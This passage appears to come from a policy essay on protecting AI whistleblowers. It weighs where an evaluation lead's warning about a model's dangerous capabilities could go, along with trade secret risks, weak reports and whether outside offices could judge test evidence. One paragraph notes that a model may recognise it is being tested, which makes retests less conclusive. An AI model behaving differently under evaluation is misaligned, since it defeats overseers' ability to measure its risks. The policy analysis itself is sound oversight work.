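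LawAI wants reports to go to an agency that already knows how to handle sensitive information about AI security. In 2025 it suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, if the government kept the Biden administration's reporting requirements for AI developers, which the bureau administered.

To deal with the evaluation lead's report, the office would need secure handling, staff who had run dangerous-capability tests, the power to obtain the company's test records, and enough access to the model to run longer tests. It should also be able to demand a written answer from the company. The European Commission already has some of these powers, but the California Attorney General has no clear power to act on a warning about a lawful release.

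The power to delay a release would be the most controversial one to give a government office. Without it, the office could still determine whether the model became more dangerous when testers gave it more attempts, and directors might hesitate to ignore a government finding. If they ignored it anyway, the office could only warn others.

Congress would also need to extend trade secret immunity to reports of lawful dangers. Otherwise the law might bar the company from firing the lead for describing the tests but still let it sue the lead for revealing trade secrets.

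### Whether wider reporting would expose trade secrets

The AI companies' best-known argument against broader protection concerns trade secrets. The Information reported that they used it in lobbying, but that is a second-hand account of their position. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, so it evidently doesn't oppose every law of this kind.

LawAI accepts part of the argument. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could get a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it.

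These are good reasons not to protect every public disclosure, but they apply much less to the recipients considered here. Third Opinion forbids users to submit confidential information, and embedded evaluators work under terms that let the company protect its secrets. If the recipient is a government office, LawAI suggests that lawmakers could protect only reports made to that office, giving companies more control over where the information goes. This compromise would have a serious drawback if it also removed protection for telling a manager or a member of Congress.

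An office that collected descriptions of weak safeguards at every leading developer would still be an obvious target for spies. It could reduce this risk by accepting a general description first and examining the most sensitive evidence at the company.

### Weak reports and repeated challenges

A recipient that accepts any worry about danger may get a lot of bad reports. The SEC's report to Congress for fiscal year 2025 highlighted a similar problem with frivolous claims for whistleblower awards, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). But the SEC can pay a successful whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An office that paid nothing would attract fewer people motivated by money.

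The US Justice Department's figures are more encouraging. Its Criminal Division received over 300 tips in about four months and found that almost 40% deserved further investigation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The tips concerned suspected crimes, which are probably easier to screen than disagreements over a model. Still, an AI office would hear from a much smaller workforce and could ask each person who reports what the model did, how someone might be hurt and how soon.

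Third Opinion could reduce the number of weak reports by reassuring people whose worries turn out to be unfounded. The embedded evaluators have less time. Complaints could easily overwhelm a six-week pilot, so the evaluators would need to be free to set most of them aside.

Companies also have reason to worry about employees who won't accept a decision. After losing an argument with the executives, the lead could take the same objection to Compliance, then to an evaluator and then to a government office. This hardly matters if the recipient can only advise, but an office that can delay releases could cause expensive disruption.

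The office could refuse to reconsider an objection unless there is new evidence, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now checks whether it has already dealt with an issue. This answers most of the worry, as long as the company's own decision doesn't count as the first review. Nobody independent has looked at the objection at that point, even if the executives who approved the release consider it settled.

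### Whether the recipients could judge the evidence

The objection that outsiders may not know who is right is harder to answer. METR had unusually deep access for its November study of Anthropic, yet reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A lawyer answering a hotline would be very unlikely to judge such evidence better.

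The recipient can sometimes help without deciding whether a model is safe. If the lead reports that the testers stopped too early, an office with access to the model could run the same tasks several hundred more times and see whether the model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. If it does, the lead was right about the tests. If it doesn't, the result would be less conclusive, especially if the model had recognised that it was being tested, but it would still give the lead and the executives something more useful to discuss than how many attempts are enough.

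This reply works only if the office has the staff and computing power to run the tests. Otherwise, the office could send disputes to a panel of outside specialists, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends them to a panel of its own experts. But many of the people who understand these tests best have worked for the AI companies, hope to, or have close friends there, so the office would have to check for conflicts of interest before choosing panelists.
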